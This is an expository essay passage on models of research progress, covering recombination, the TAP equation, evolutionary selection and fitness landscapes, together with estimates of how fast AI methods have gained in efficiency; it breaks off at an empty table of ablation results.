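Trials drawn from a Pareto distribution and recipes drawn from a thin-tailed one can produce the same steady growth, but only the thin-tailed case requires the number of new records per year to rise. Each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, which yields about 0.69 new records on average. If recipe quality is exponentially distributed, each record improves on the previous best by about 14% when there are 10 ingredients, but by only 3.6% when there are 40.

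The total number of patents is evidence for thin tails, but Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents in their wording but resemble later ones. Their number quadrupled between 1900 and 1980, and by the end of the century it was more than twenty times its 1900 level. However, it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980, and computing accounts for much of the later surge. Excluding computers and electronics, the number of breakthrough patents has grown by 2.0% a year since 1950. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3–4.4% a year since 1970, but publications don't have to improve on earlier work.

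These counts help to distinguish thin tails from Pareto tails, but they don't show that researchers combine ideas. Any other process that increased the number of trials as quickly would also produce a rising flow of small ideas, and Jones acknowledges that the base of 2 in 2ᴺ isn't essential.

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) looked for combinations of technologies in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. Overall, 77% of patents have at least two codes, and the share with only one has fallen from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12%. About 60% of new patents introduce a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this figure has barely changed in two centuries. An earlier study that Jones cites finds a rise from 50% in the 1800s to over 75%, so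 the apparent stability may depend on the counting method.

New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while patents and combinations continued to multiply. Some of this slowdown may come from the classification, because examiners also apply each new code to older patents that fit, which makes its first appearance earlier. If the slowdown is real and codes are Jones's ingredients, it is a problem for his model, in which the number of ingredients must grow exponentially. Jones could reply that ingredients enter the model only when researchers evaluate recipes that use them, and that there may be a large backlog of ingredients still to be evaluated. He could also reply that new combinations can themselves serve as ingredients, and that patent codes may miss many of these.

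Drugs have more clearly defined parts. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, breaks anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of known groups, and 13% contained a group that no earlier drug had. Recombination became more common over time, but among drugs that reached clinical trials, patents for those with new groups had a larger effect on the company's share price and received more citations.

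Teng also fits a growth model to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. But the long-run result follows partly from Teng's assumption that firms looking for new ingredients increasingly rediscover ones that others already have. The direct evidence shows that recombination is common in drug discovery, and that counting combinations alone understates the value of new ingredients.

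### When combinations explode

If new items become ingredients and nothing limits testing, growth can become explosive. The *TAP equation*, named after the "theory of the adjacent possible", describes this process:

M(t + 1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed over i from 2 to M(t).

M is the number of items, and μ is the share that drops out of use at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) shows how fast M can grow. If every combination succeeds and nothing drops out, 2 items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

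If only one combination in 10,000 succeeds, the explosion comes later. Starting from two items, the first new item takes at most 10,000 steps. Each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, so the next takes at most half as long. The waits of 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and so on total less than 20,000 steps. In a simulation, the explosion came after 7,800 steps.

Losing old items does not make growth steady. With two initial items and a success rate of 1%, the number of items explodes after 85 steps if none are lost and after 167 steps if 0.4% are lost at each step. If 1% are lost at each step, all items eventually disappear. The number stays constant only at a loss rate of exactly 0.5%, and the slightest deviation upsets this balance. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) proves that a random version of the process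 either explodes or dies out with probability 1.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution as the takeoff of a process that had gone on slowly for at least 200,000 years. The model's overall pattern of slow growth followed by fast growth fits this history, but Weitzman's model predicts the same pattern. Over the past century, however, output per person has grown at a fairly constant rate instead of exploding.

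A steady trend doesn't rule out a later explosion. In one variant of the TAP equation, most new items are changes to a single existing item, and combinations succeed only once in a million. Growth is then almost perfectly exponential for about 200 steps before combinations dominate. A forecaster who looked only at those steps would have almost no warning. An AI lab, however, would run out of testing capacity long before the number of methods became astronomical.

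Growth can also stay finite because old ideas become less useful. If any two inventions can combine, the number of new inventions per year is proportional to N², where N is the number so far, and N becomes infinite at a finite date. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, add ageing by giving each invention a weight of e^(−γa), where a is the number of inventions made since. The weights of all inventions add up to a usable stock of

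U = (1 − e^(−γN))/γ,

and yearly output is proportional to U² instead of N². If γ is 1/1,000, the usable stock is about 390 after 500 inventions and 860 after 2,000, and it never exceeds 1,000. Yearly output therefore levels off, and the total grows only linearly.

The result depends on how quickly inventions age. Exponential ageing limits the usable stock to a fixed size. If an invention's weight instead falls as a power of its age, a^(−γ), old inventions keep some use for much longer, and combinations of two still explode as long as γ is below 1/2. Similarly, the fixed loss rate in the TAP equation doesn't prevent an explosion, because the remaining stock can still grow without limit.

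Solé and colleagues also fitted the version without ageing to US patents since 1980, and this fit put the explosion in 2027. Data from earlier periods fit growth laws with no explosion, and they concede that choosing the period is far from simple.

AI methods seem to become obsolete at very different rates. Adam remained in use after the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while many techniques for LSTMs did not. The model measures a method's age by the number of later inventions instead of in years, so if AI agents produced many new methods quickly, existing methods would also become obsolete sooner.

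### Which combinations become components

The TAP equation treats every new item as an equally good ingredient. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, ask when it helps to turn a combination into a component. In their example, a child glues together Lego pieces that often occur together, such as wheels and axles. Toys that use the glued piece become easier to build, but the child has one more kind of piece to choose from. Another child, who glues together pieces that rarely occur together, ends up with fewer toys.

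They tested this on English words made of letters, recipes made of ingredients, and therapies made of several drugs. For every combination of up to five components that occurs in at least one product, they calculated whether adding it as a single component would increase the number of products one can make from a random selection of components.

| Domain | Combinations tested | Combinations that help | Share |
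|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% |
| Recipes | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% |
| Drug therapies | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% |

Between 97% and 99% of the helpful combinations were themselves complete products, such as a word inside a longer word. Adding the best pair as a component 20 times in a row multiplied the number of products by 2 to 28, depending on the domain.

The test starts from a list of finished products and ignores the order in which people invented them, but it still suggests that models like the TAP equation overstate how much most new combinations contribute to later ones. If the same is true of AI research, the number of new methods is a poor measure of progress, because most of them aren't useful for building later methods.

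### How far apart the parts are

Methods from neighbouring fields are usually easy to combine but yield small gains. Distant methods seldom fit together, but a success is worth more. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model how AI changes the distance that firms choose. A combination at distance d succeeds with probability e^(−βd/λ) and pays d^η if it does, with η between 0 and 1. The variable λ, which they call AI power, determines how well AI helps researchers to bridge distant fields. The expected payoff is highest at

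d = ηλ/β,

so firms choose a distance proportional to AI power. The model defines AI power as

λ = m^φ × a^κ × (1 − a)^(1−κ),

where m is the productivity of AI and a is the share of research tasks it performs. Suppose κ is 0.6. The chosen distance then peaks when AI does 60% of the tasks. It is 68% of the peak when AI does 20% of them, 73% at 90%, 31% at 99% and zero at 100%. A distance of zero also means that successes are worth nothing, so knowledge stops growing.

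Bazzichi and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. AI tools may steer research towards well-explored fields with plenty of data, and researchers who use similar tools may converge on the same ideas. AI's help with unfamiliar fields outweighs these effects up to a point.

But the collapse at full automation comes directly from the factor (1 − a)^(1−κ), which is zero when humans do nothing, no matter how good the AI is. Without that factor, the chosen distance would rise all the way to full automation. The evidence cited for this factor comes from studies of earlier AI tools used alongside human researchers. One of these studies, by Toner-Rodgers, is no longer usable because MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data. The model gives a reason to watch for repetitive research as automation increases, but it can't establish that fully automated research would stagnate.

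In a fuller version of the model, better AI also helps a firm's rivals, who then replace its innovations sooner. This makes distant, risky combinations less attractive. When AI becomes cheaper in the simulations, more firms enter, each aims for closer combinations, and knowledge grows more slowly. The proof that this version has a steady growth path only works if AI power stays above a minimum, which it doesn't close to full automation.

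### The Transformer as a recombination

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 for translating text. Most of its parts already existed. Attention, which lets a network draw on the most relevant words of a text as it processes each one, came from a 2014 translation system built on recurrent networks. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, came from ResNet, an image-recognition network. Layer normalisation, the Adam optimiser and the division into an encoder and a decoder were also in use before 2017, as was attention within a single text.

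The Transformer's main new component was multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side and joins their results. The most consequential change was removing the recurrent network, which attention had supported in earlier translation systems. This let the Transformer process all the words of a training text at once. Removing a component can be represented in Jones's recipes, where each ingredient is either in or out, but not in Weitzman's pairs, which only join things.

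Whether multi-head attention counts as new depends on which ingredients are on the list. If the list includes attention and standard matrix operations, multi-head attention is a recombination of several copies of attention and some of those operations. If the list includes only additions, multiplications and a few other simple functions, any AI method is a recombination, but calling it one reveals little about how researchers found it. On a coarser list, new components do appear, and the models describe at most how often. Jones has an equation for how quickly researchers work through new ingredients, and Teng has one for how quickly firms acquire them. Neither equation explains why attention appeared in 2014 or what the next such component might be.

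The models also do little to explain why most combinations fail. Youn and colleagues suggest that habits and institutions keep research on established paths, and that many combinations, such as an espresso-making toothbrush, would be of no use to anyone. In Jones's basic model, quality is random, so two recipes that share 19 of 20 ingredients are no more alike in quality than any other two, and a failed trial rules out only the recipe that failed. Real methods, however, often fail because particular parts don't work well together. If two of 20 ingredients always clash, the quarter of possible recipes that contain both will fail, and a lab that discovers the clash can skip about 262,000 of the roughly one million recipes.

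## Research as variation, selection and inheritance

Models of repeated trials and of recombination mostly assume that later researchers inherit what earlier ones found. Evolutionary models describe how methods pass from one researcher to the next, and in them a field can find a good method and then lose it.

The account goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that knowledge grows through *blind variation and selective retention*. People produce ideas without knowing which ones will work, and keep those that do. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, quotes Campbell's reasoning that existing knowledge can only partly guide the search for new knowledge, and the rest is "fumbling in the dark". Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, think this kind of explanation is useful far beyond biology and the study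 of knowledge.

In AI research, the variants are proposed changes to methods, such as a new optimiser or a different data filter. Other researchers select among these changes by adopting some of them, and leaderboards and available hardware influence their choices. Researchers inherit methods through code, papers and people. Code can pass on a method exactly, a paper usually leaves out details, and a researcher who changes jobs brings tricks nobody wrote down.

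Inheritance greatly reduces the number of trials a search needs. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares two ways of opening a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. At one random guess per second, opening it takes about 10²⁵ years on average. If every correct letter stays in place once found, it takes ten minutes at most, even if the letters have to be found in order. In AI research, researchers can rarely tell so clearly from their experiments which parts of a recipe are already right.

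### How blind the guesses are

Researchers can object here, as with repeated trials, that they don't guess blindly. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) shows that much of this dispute depends on which of three things "blind" means. Variation is *random* if all variants are equally likely. It is *undirected* if a variant's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to appear. It is *unjustified* if nobody knows beforehand whether the variant is any good.

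Suppose a lab tests new optimisers more often than new architectures because optimisers take fewer lines of code. Its variation is non-random, but it is undirected as long as ease of coding is unrelated to the chance of success. If the lab tests optimisers because its last training runs were unstable, its variation is directed but still unjustified, because the lab doesn't know whether the new optimiser will help.

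Biologists call mutation blind because it is undirected. Kronfeldner argues that scientific hypotheses are not blind, citing the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both form the idea and judge it, so he was more likely to think of ideas that would pass the test. In psychological studies, too, experts usually do better than novices on problems that need a creative solution, because their knowledge narrows the search. AI researchers also mostly propose changes that look promising given earlier results.

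Defenders of Campbell have two main replies. The first, in *Where guesses come from* (1989), accepts that rules of thumb direct researchers' guesses, but compares these rules to preadaptations, the existing biological structures from which complex organs later evolve. But such structures reflect only past selection, whereas a researcher's knowledge also affects whether the new idea survives.

The other reply is to define blindness as a lack of justification. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) points out that Campbell never required variation to be random, and defines the creativity of an idea as

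c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

where p is the chance that the idea comes to mind at once, u is its usefulness, and v is how well its inventor already knows that usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1, and an idea is blind to the extent that v is low. With p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, creativity is about 0.41. If the inventor is already certain of the idea's usefulness, creativity is zero. Every creative idea is therefore partly blind by definition. Kronfeldner rejects this kind of defence as trivial, since hardly anyone thinks that scientists know in advance which ideas will work.

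For a model of AI research, the success rate of the guesses matters more than the word used to describe them. Guidance, like the filter in the repeated-trials model, speeds up the search, but selection still has to remove the bad ideas that get through.

### Choosing methods and changing them

A field's methods can get better because researchers switch to better ones or because they improve methods while copying them. The *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two. Let z be a method's score, w the number of labs using it afterwards for each lab that used it before, and Δz the change in its score as labs copy it. Then

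change in average score = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄,

where E is the average over the labs at the start and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if better methods gain users.

Suppose 50 labs use a method that scores 10 and another 50 use one that scores 12, so the average score is 11. Later, 25 labs use the weaker method (w = 0.5) and 75 use the better one (w = 1.5). The average of w × z is (0.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 12)/2 = 11.5, and subtracting 11 gives a covariance of 0.5. If every lab copies exactly, the new average score is 11.5, and selection accounts for the whole gain. The table adds two cases in which the 75 labs change the better method as they copy it.

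| Score that the 75 labs get from the better method | Gain from selection | Gain from changes in copying | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (exact copies) | 0.5 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 13 (improved copies) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 12.25 |
| 11 (poor copies) | 0.5 | −0.75 | 10.75 |

When the copies are poor, the field gets worse on average, even though half of the labs that used the weaker method switched to the better one.

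In *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, Mesoudi (2020) distinguishes the two processes named in the title. In cultural selection, people make small and often undirected changes, and others preferentially copy the versions that work. In biased transformation, people change what they copy in a consistent direction. Mesoudi warns against treating the terms of the Price equation as direct measures of these processes, because the copying term also includes other influences, such as changes in the environment. For example, if a new chip makes the better method faster in all 75 labs, the speedup appears in the equation as a change in copying.

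Mesoudi simulated a population whose members each hold a trait with a value between 0 and 100, starting at around 10. In every round, each newcomer copies either the best member of the previous round or a random one, then alters the copy. The trait rises towards 100 if newcomers copy the best member, even when the alterations are random, and also if the alterations tend upwards, even when newcomers copy at random. Steady improvement is therefore not evidence for one process over the other.

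Population size helps to distinguish selection from biased transformation, in which each researcher improves what they copy. Selection works faster in a larger population because there is more variation to choose from, while biased transformation proceeds at the same rate whatever the population size. If AI research advances mainly by selection, running more agents should speed it up. If it advances mainly by biased transformation, more skilful agents would help more than extra copies of the same agents.

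Mesoudi expects selection to dominate where good solutions are too complex for individuals to work out, as in science and modern technology. For example, the sound holes of violins developed from circles in the 10th century to the much more effective f-shape in the 18th. The steps were small enough to be accidents of craftsmanship, and makers copied the violins that sounded better. Two designs that 19th-century makers based on scientific principles sounded worse and died out. But an AI lab can test more changes in a week than a violin maker could in a lifetime, so the violin example probably understates how much AI researchers improve methods deliberately.

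### When every single change hurts

Evolutionary biologists picture the search space as a *fitness landscape*, in which each design's height is its score and its neighbours are the designs that differ from it in one choice. A search that selects only small improvements stops when no neighbour is higher, even though there may be higher peaks elsewhere.

Suppose a lab is considering three yes-or-no changes to its recipe: a new architecture, a new optimiser and a new learning-rate schedule.

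| Changes adopted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Any one | 9 |
| Any two | 8 |
| All three | 14 |

A lab that tests one change at a time rejects all three and keeps its recipe at 10. Pairs of changes look even worse. Only a lab that makes all three changes at once finds the better recipe. With 20 possible changes instead of three, there are 1,140 triples to test.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's *NK model* shows how interactions between components multiply such traps. A design has N components, and each contributes an amount that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K others. The model draws these amounts at random. If K is zero, the lab can optimise each component separately, and the landscape has a single peak. If every component depends on all the others, neighbouring designs have unrelated scores. A design with N yes-or-no choices then has a 1/(N + 1) probability of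 beating all N of its neighbours, which would make it a peak. With 20 choices, the landscape has about 50,000 peaks on average. Jones's recipes with purely random quality correspond to this case of full dependence, but Jones assumes that researchers can evaluate every recipe and so can't get stuck.

A searcher can leave a low peak by jumping to a random new design. *Universal Selection Theory* also recommends keeping a varied population and breeding new designs from the best ones. Breeding works only if useful parents survive. In the example with three changes, recipes with one or two of the changes score below the incumbent, so a field that discards every lower-scoring recipe has none left to combine into the one with all three.

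A search can reach a complex design through intermediate steps that are useful for some other purpose. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which electronic logic circuits evolved towards several goals of differing difficulty. The complex circuits appeared only after circuits of intermediate complexity had appeared.

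### Interdependence and the speed of progress

Interdependence can slow research without trapping it. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, a technology has many components, each with its own cost, and changing one component affects d components, including itself. In each trial, the searcher picks a component, draws new random costs for those d components, and keeps the new costs only if they add up to less than the old ones.

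Suppose each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component already costs 0.1. If d is 1, a new draw lowers the cost 10% of the time. If d is 3, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6 = 0.45%, or about 1 in 220.

After many trials t, the total cost falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and equals 1 in the example. The number of components drops out, so a large technology with few interactions eventually improves as quickly as a small one. Halving the cost takes twice as many trials if d is 1, 8 times as many if d is 3, and 64 times as many if d is 6. In industry, costs typically fall by about 20% when cumulative production doubles. If each unit produced counts as one trial, this corresponds to a γd of about 3.

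If efficiency is the inverse of cost, γd equals β in the forecasters' law, and the returns to research effort are 1/(γd). The model gives an engineering reason for diminishing returns and suggests that labs could raise the returns by designing methods whose parts can change independently. Unlike in the NK model, the search never gets permanently stuck, because a cheaper version of every component can always be drawn.

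In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve through a change to itself or to any component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The slowest-improving component determines the pace of the whole technology. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four components tied for slowest, costs fell fairly steadily. When a single component lagged behind, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, and runs with identical designs diverged widely by chance. A long plateau in such a technology is therefore weak evidence that progress has ended.

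McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than their random trials. Their model also fixes which components affect each other, although a new architecture can change that. Applying the model to AI would require estimates of d and γ. Gundlach and colleagues found that combined gains fall short of the product of the separate gains, which shows that AI components interact but not how many components each change affects.

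### Two experiments on inheritance

Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, tested whether people's preconceptions hold back a chain of inventors. They recruited 1,250 people online to design virtual arrowheads by setting their length and width. Each participant saw the previous participant's arrowhead for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tested four variations and submitted a final design for the next person. The score rose smoothly towards a single best design worth 1,000 points, so there was no inferior local optimum where participants could get stuck.

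A separate group of 250 participants only copied arrowheads from memory, which showed the shape that people's memories drift towards. The other 1,000 worked in four environments, each with 25 chains of ten people. The environments differed only in the location of the best design.

| Best design compared with the remembered shape | Average score |
|---|---|
| Close in width and length | 950 |
| Far in width only | 934 |
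| Far in length only | 883 |
| Far in both | 856 |

The difference between the two lowest scores was not statistically significant. The chains stopped improving after about the third generation, before reaching the best design. Simulated searchers without preconceptions, which kept the best of four random variations, reached it in every environment.

Thompson and Griffiths explain this with a model in which each generation moves the design uphill but also pulls it back towards the remembered shape. If a generation closes 40% of the gap to the best design and memory pulls the design 20% of the way back to the remembered shape, the chain settles two-thirds of the way from the remembered shape to the best design. Further generations don't help. The strength of the pull is

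λ = σ²/(σ² + δ²),

where σ² is the noise in copying and δ² is the spread of designs that people find plausible. If copying is perfect, σ² is zero and the pull disappears.

The second experiment gave people a choice of whom to copy. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, recruited 3,450 participants for 20 populations, each running for 12 generations. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, with as few comparisons as possible. From the second generation on, they learned from people in the previous generation. Participants in only ten of the 20 populations could see their potential teachers' scores.

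Two methods came to dominate. *Selection sort* always makes the same 15 comparisons, so it is easy to explain. In *gnome sort*, each comparison depends on the results so far. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to learn. In the first generation, whose members worked alone, 16% used selection sort and 13% used gnome sort. By the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations in which teachers' scores were hidden, and gnome sort dominated eight of the ten in which they were visible. Average performance, out of a maximum of 1, rose from 0.33 in the first generation to 0.43 with hidden scores and 0.51 with visible scores.

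Gnome sort needed the extra learners that visible scores attracted, because it was hard to pass on. About 65% of those who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. If only 35% of learners master a method, each user needs almost three learners to keep the number of users constant.

Both experiments show that inheritance can determine which methods survive, independently of how many people are searching. They can't show how large the effect is in AI research, because the participants were strangers doing short tasks with exact scores, whereas AI researchers spend years on problems where scores are noisy. AI researchers can also copy code, which removes most of the copying errors behind the arrowhead result, though preconceptions could still influence which code they run or maintain. *Hybrid social learning in human-Algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports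 that algorithms can improve performance, but that human bias may stop people from preserving the algorithms' solutions. If so, human researchers might drop good methods found by AI agents because the methods seem strange.

### Whether the account predicts anything

In Kortum's model, the order of past trials doesn't affect what a field finds next, and nobody loses a technique. In evolutionary models with rugged landscapes and imperfect copying, the order matters. Two labs with the same budget but different starting recipes can end up on different peaks and stay there.

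Mesoudi simulated this with groups of ten people who could develop three lines of technique, each with five levels. Isolated groups advanced along different lines, but with occasional migration between groups, all of them reached the top of the best line. Mesoudi also cites earlier experiments and models in which full contact made groups settle too early on a poor option. A field in which every lab immediately copies the leader could therefore do worse than one with some isolation. Lu and colleagues' finding that ideas dwindle after a breakthrough would fit this. In a fixed-pool model, sharing the best method found so far does not cause this problem.

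Lock-in can arise even without a trap in the landscape. Suppose ten successive improvements of 10% have brought an incumbent to about 2.6 times its original level. A new rival that starts at 1.5 times that original level loses every early comparison. A field that judges methods by their current performance will drop the rival, even though the same ten improvements would take it to 3.9 times the incumbent's original level.

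Fields can also lose methods they have adopted. Arthur shows that cumulative selection breaks down above an *error threshold*, at which copying destroys gains as fast as search adds them. If a recipe has 20 useful features and each has a 5% chance of being lost whenever a lab rebuilds the recipe, the lab loses one feature per rebuild on average. A lab that finds fewer than one new feature per rebuild therefore loses features overall. Some recombination models include losses, but at the same rate for every method. In the sorting experiment, the better method was more likely to disappear, because it was harder to learn.

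Critics object that such an account can be fitted to any history. Its defenders can credit selection when a good method spreads and blame lock-in or poor copying when one vanishes. *Universal Selection Theory* replies that Campbell's claim could turn out to be false, since knowledge might instead come from passively absorbing observations. This reply doesn't help much with AI research, because every search model already assumes that researchers try things and keep some of them.

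The psychologist Dean Simonton derived a more testable prediction from Campbell's theory. Under his *equal-odds rule*, the share of a creator's works that succeed doesn't depend on how many works they produce. Several studies have challenged this rule, and *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* now calls the step from single thoughts to finished works misleading. The version of the theory that replaced the one behind this rule follows from a definition instead of making a testable prediction.

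The predictions about lock-in and loss are easier to test, provided that researchers measure a method's quality separately from its popularity. They could tune abandoned methods as carefully as the current standard ones and compare them at equal compute. If the abandoned methods almost never win, AI research loses little through lock-in or faulty inheritance, and the simpler models of repeated trials would describe it nearly as well.

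## How much AI methods have improved, and which changes did it

It is hard to measure how fast AI methods improve, because newer models usually also use more compute. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects with statistical studies of published models and with experiments that re-run old methods under equal conditions. Most statistical studies find that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several-fold a year. The experiments suggest that a few changes account for most of this improvement, and that their benefits grew as labs trained bigger models.

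### Holding performance fixed

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate using image recognition. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 vision model, as a fixed target and trained later networks until they matched it. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

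The table splits the gain into two factors: how many fewer passes through the training images a network needed, and how much less computation each pass took.

| Network | Fewer passes | Cheaper passes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (second version) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet learned in far fewer passes than AlexNet, although each pass cost more than twice as much. ShuffleNet owed more to cheaper passes.

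Small choices in the measurement change the total considerably. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and counting only those 62 would have cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also trained the newer networks with a smoother learning-rate schedule than AlexNet's, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

### Separating methods from compute by regression

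For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to more than 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation gives a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In its main form, the equation is

L = A/(N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β.

N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable internal numbers), D is the amount of training text, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more useful. The regression finds the constants that best fit the published losses. It can separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods because the data include models of different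 sizes from the same year and models of the same size from different years.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. If better methods increase the effective N at rate a and the effective D at rate b, effective compute grows at rate a + b. For example, if the effective N doubles every 24 months and the effective D doubles every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

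In the preferred version of the regression, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their results to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, or a doubling every 7.5 months. Over the same nine years, the slow end of the confidence interval gives a gain of about 190-fold, and the fast end gives 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that their data contain no observed gain as large as 10,000-fold.

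The interval is wide partly because labs introduced better methods and bigger models at the same time. If each year's models had used exactly four times the compute of the previous year's, no regression could separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. The estimate depends on exceptions to the trend, such as small recent models and large old ones.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a further problem. The equation assumes that all labs in a given year have equally good methods, but a lab may choose how much data to use based on how good its methods are. Suppose one lab's methods make its text ten times as useful, so it trains on a tenth as much text as a rival and gets the same loss. In the regression, the rival's extra text then appears to have had no effect. This makes the estimated value of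 data too low, and so the share of improvement over the years attributed to better methods is too high. The bias is in the opposite direction if the labs with the best methods also use the most data.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when better labs tended to use less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to use more (a correlation of 0.5). The exact figures depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

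There is some evidence that the real bias is upwards. Experiments that hold methods fixed find a β of about 0.37, while the regression found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that it is about nine times too high. Applying this correction to all of effective compute would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to over six years and reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Controlled experiments find a larger gain from the change from LSTMs to modern Transformers alone, so the full correction is probably too large. Whitfill also warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

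### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the value of compute separately. They first combine scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, a method that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b measures the quality of a model's methods. To find k, they compare models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each generation share the same methods and data. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

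This avoids much of the confusion between size and date, but each generation contains only four models. Estimated progress is 5-fold a year in the first generation, 4-fold in the second and 20-fold in the third. Added compute improved capability less in the third generation, so the equation attributes more of the overall improvement to methods. The equation also assumes that k never changes, which rules out methods that work better at larger scales.

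Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow for differences between labs. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and divided each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of compute, release period, developer and everything else. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or about 3.4-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

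The differences between models were much larger than this shared progress. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. In this regression, 41 times as much compute corresponds to a score of 47% rather than 20%. Mertens and colleagues suggest that specialisation, fine-tuning and experimentation explain some of the spread. The spread therefore doesn't show that labs know of general methods 41 times as efficient as others they use.

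The best models improved mainly through compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. Compute accounted for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Better methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 regression study, reviewed the available estimates for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes *post-training*, the stage in which labs teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions and reason. Most published estimates largely omit post-training because labs rarely disclose how much compute it takes.

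Simpler ways of estimating efficiency gains can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

Ho also doubts that discoveries alone could produce tenfold progress every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their efficiency should differ by a factor of about a million, but their architectures are fairly similar.

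### Re-running the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find the sources of the gain. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or revert one component to see how much it contributed. For each version, they tuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

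| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
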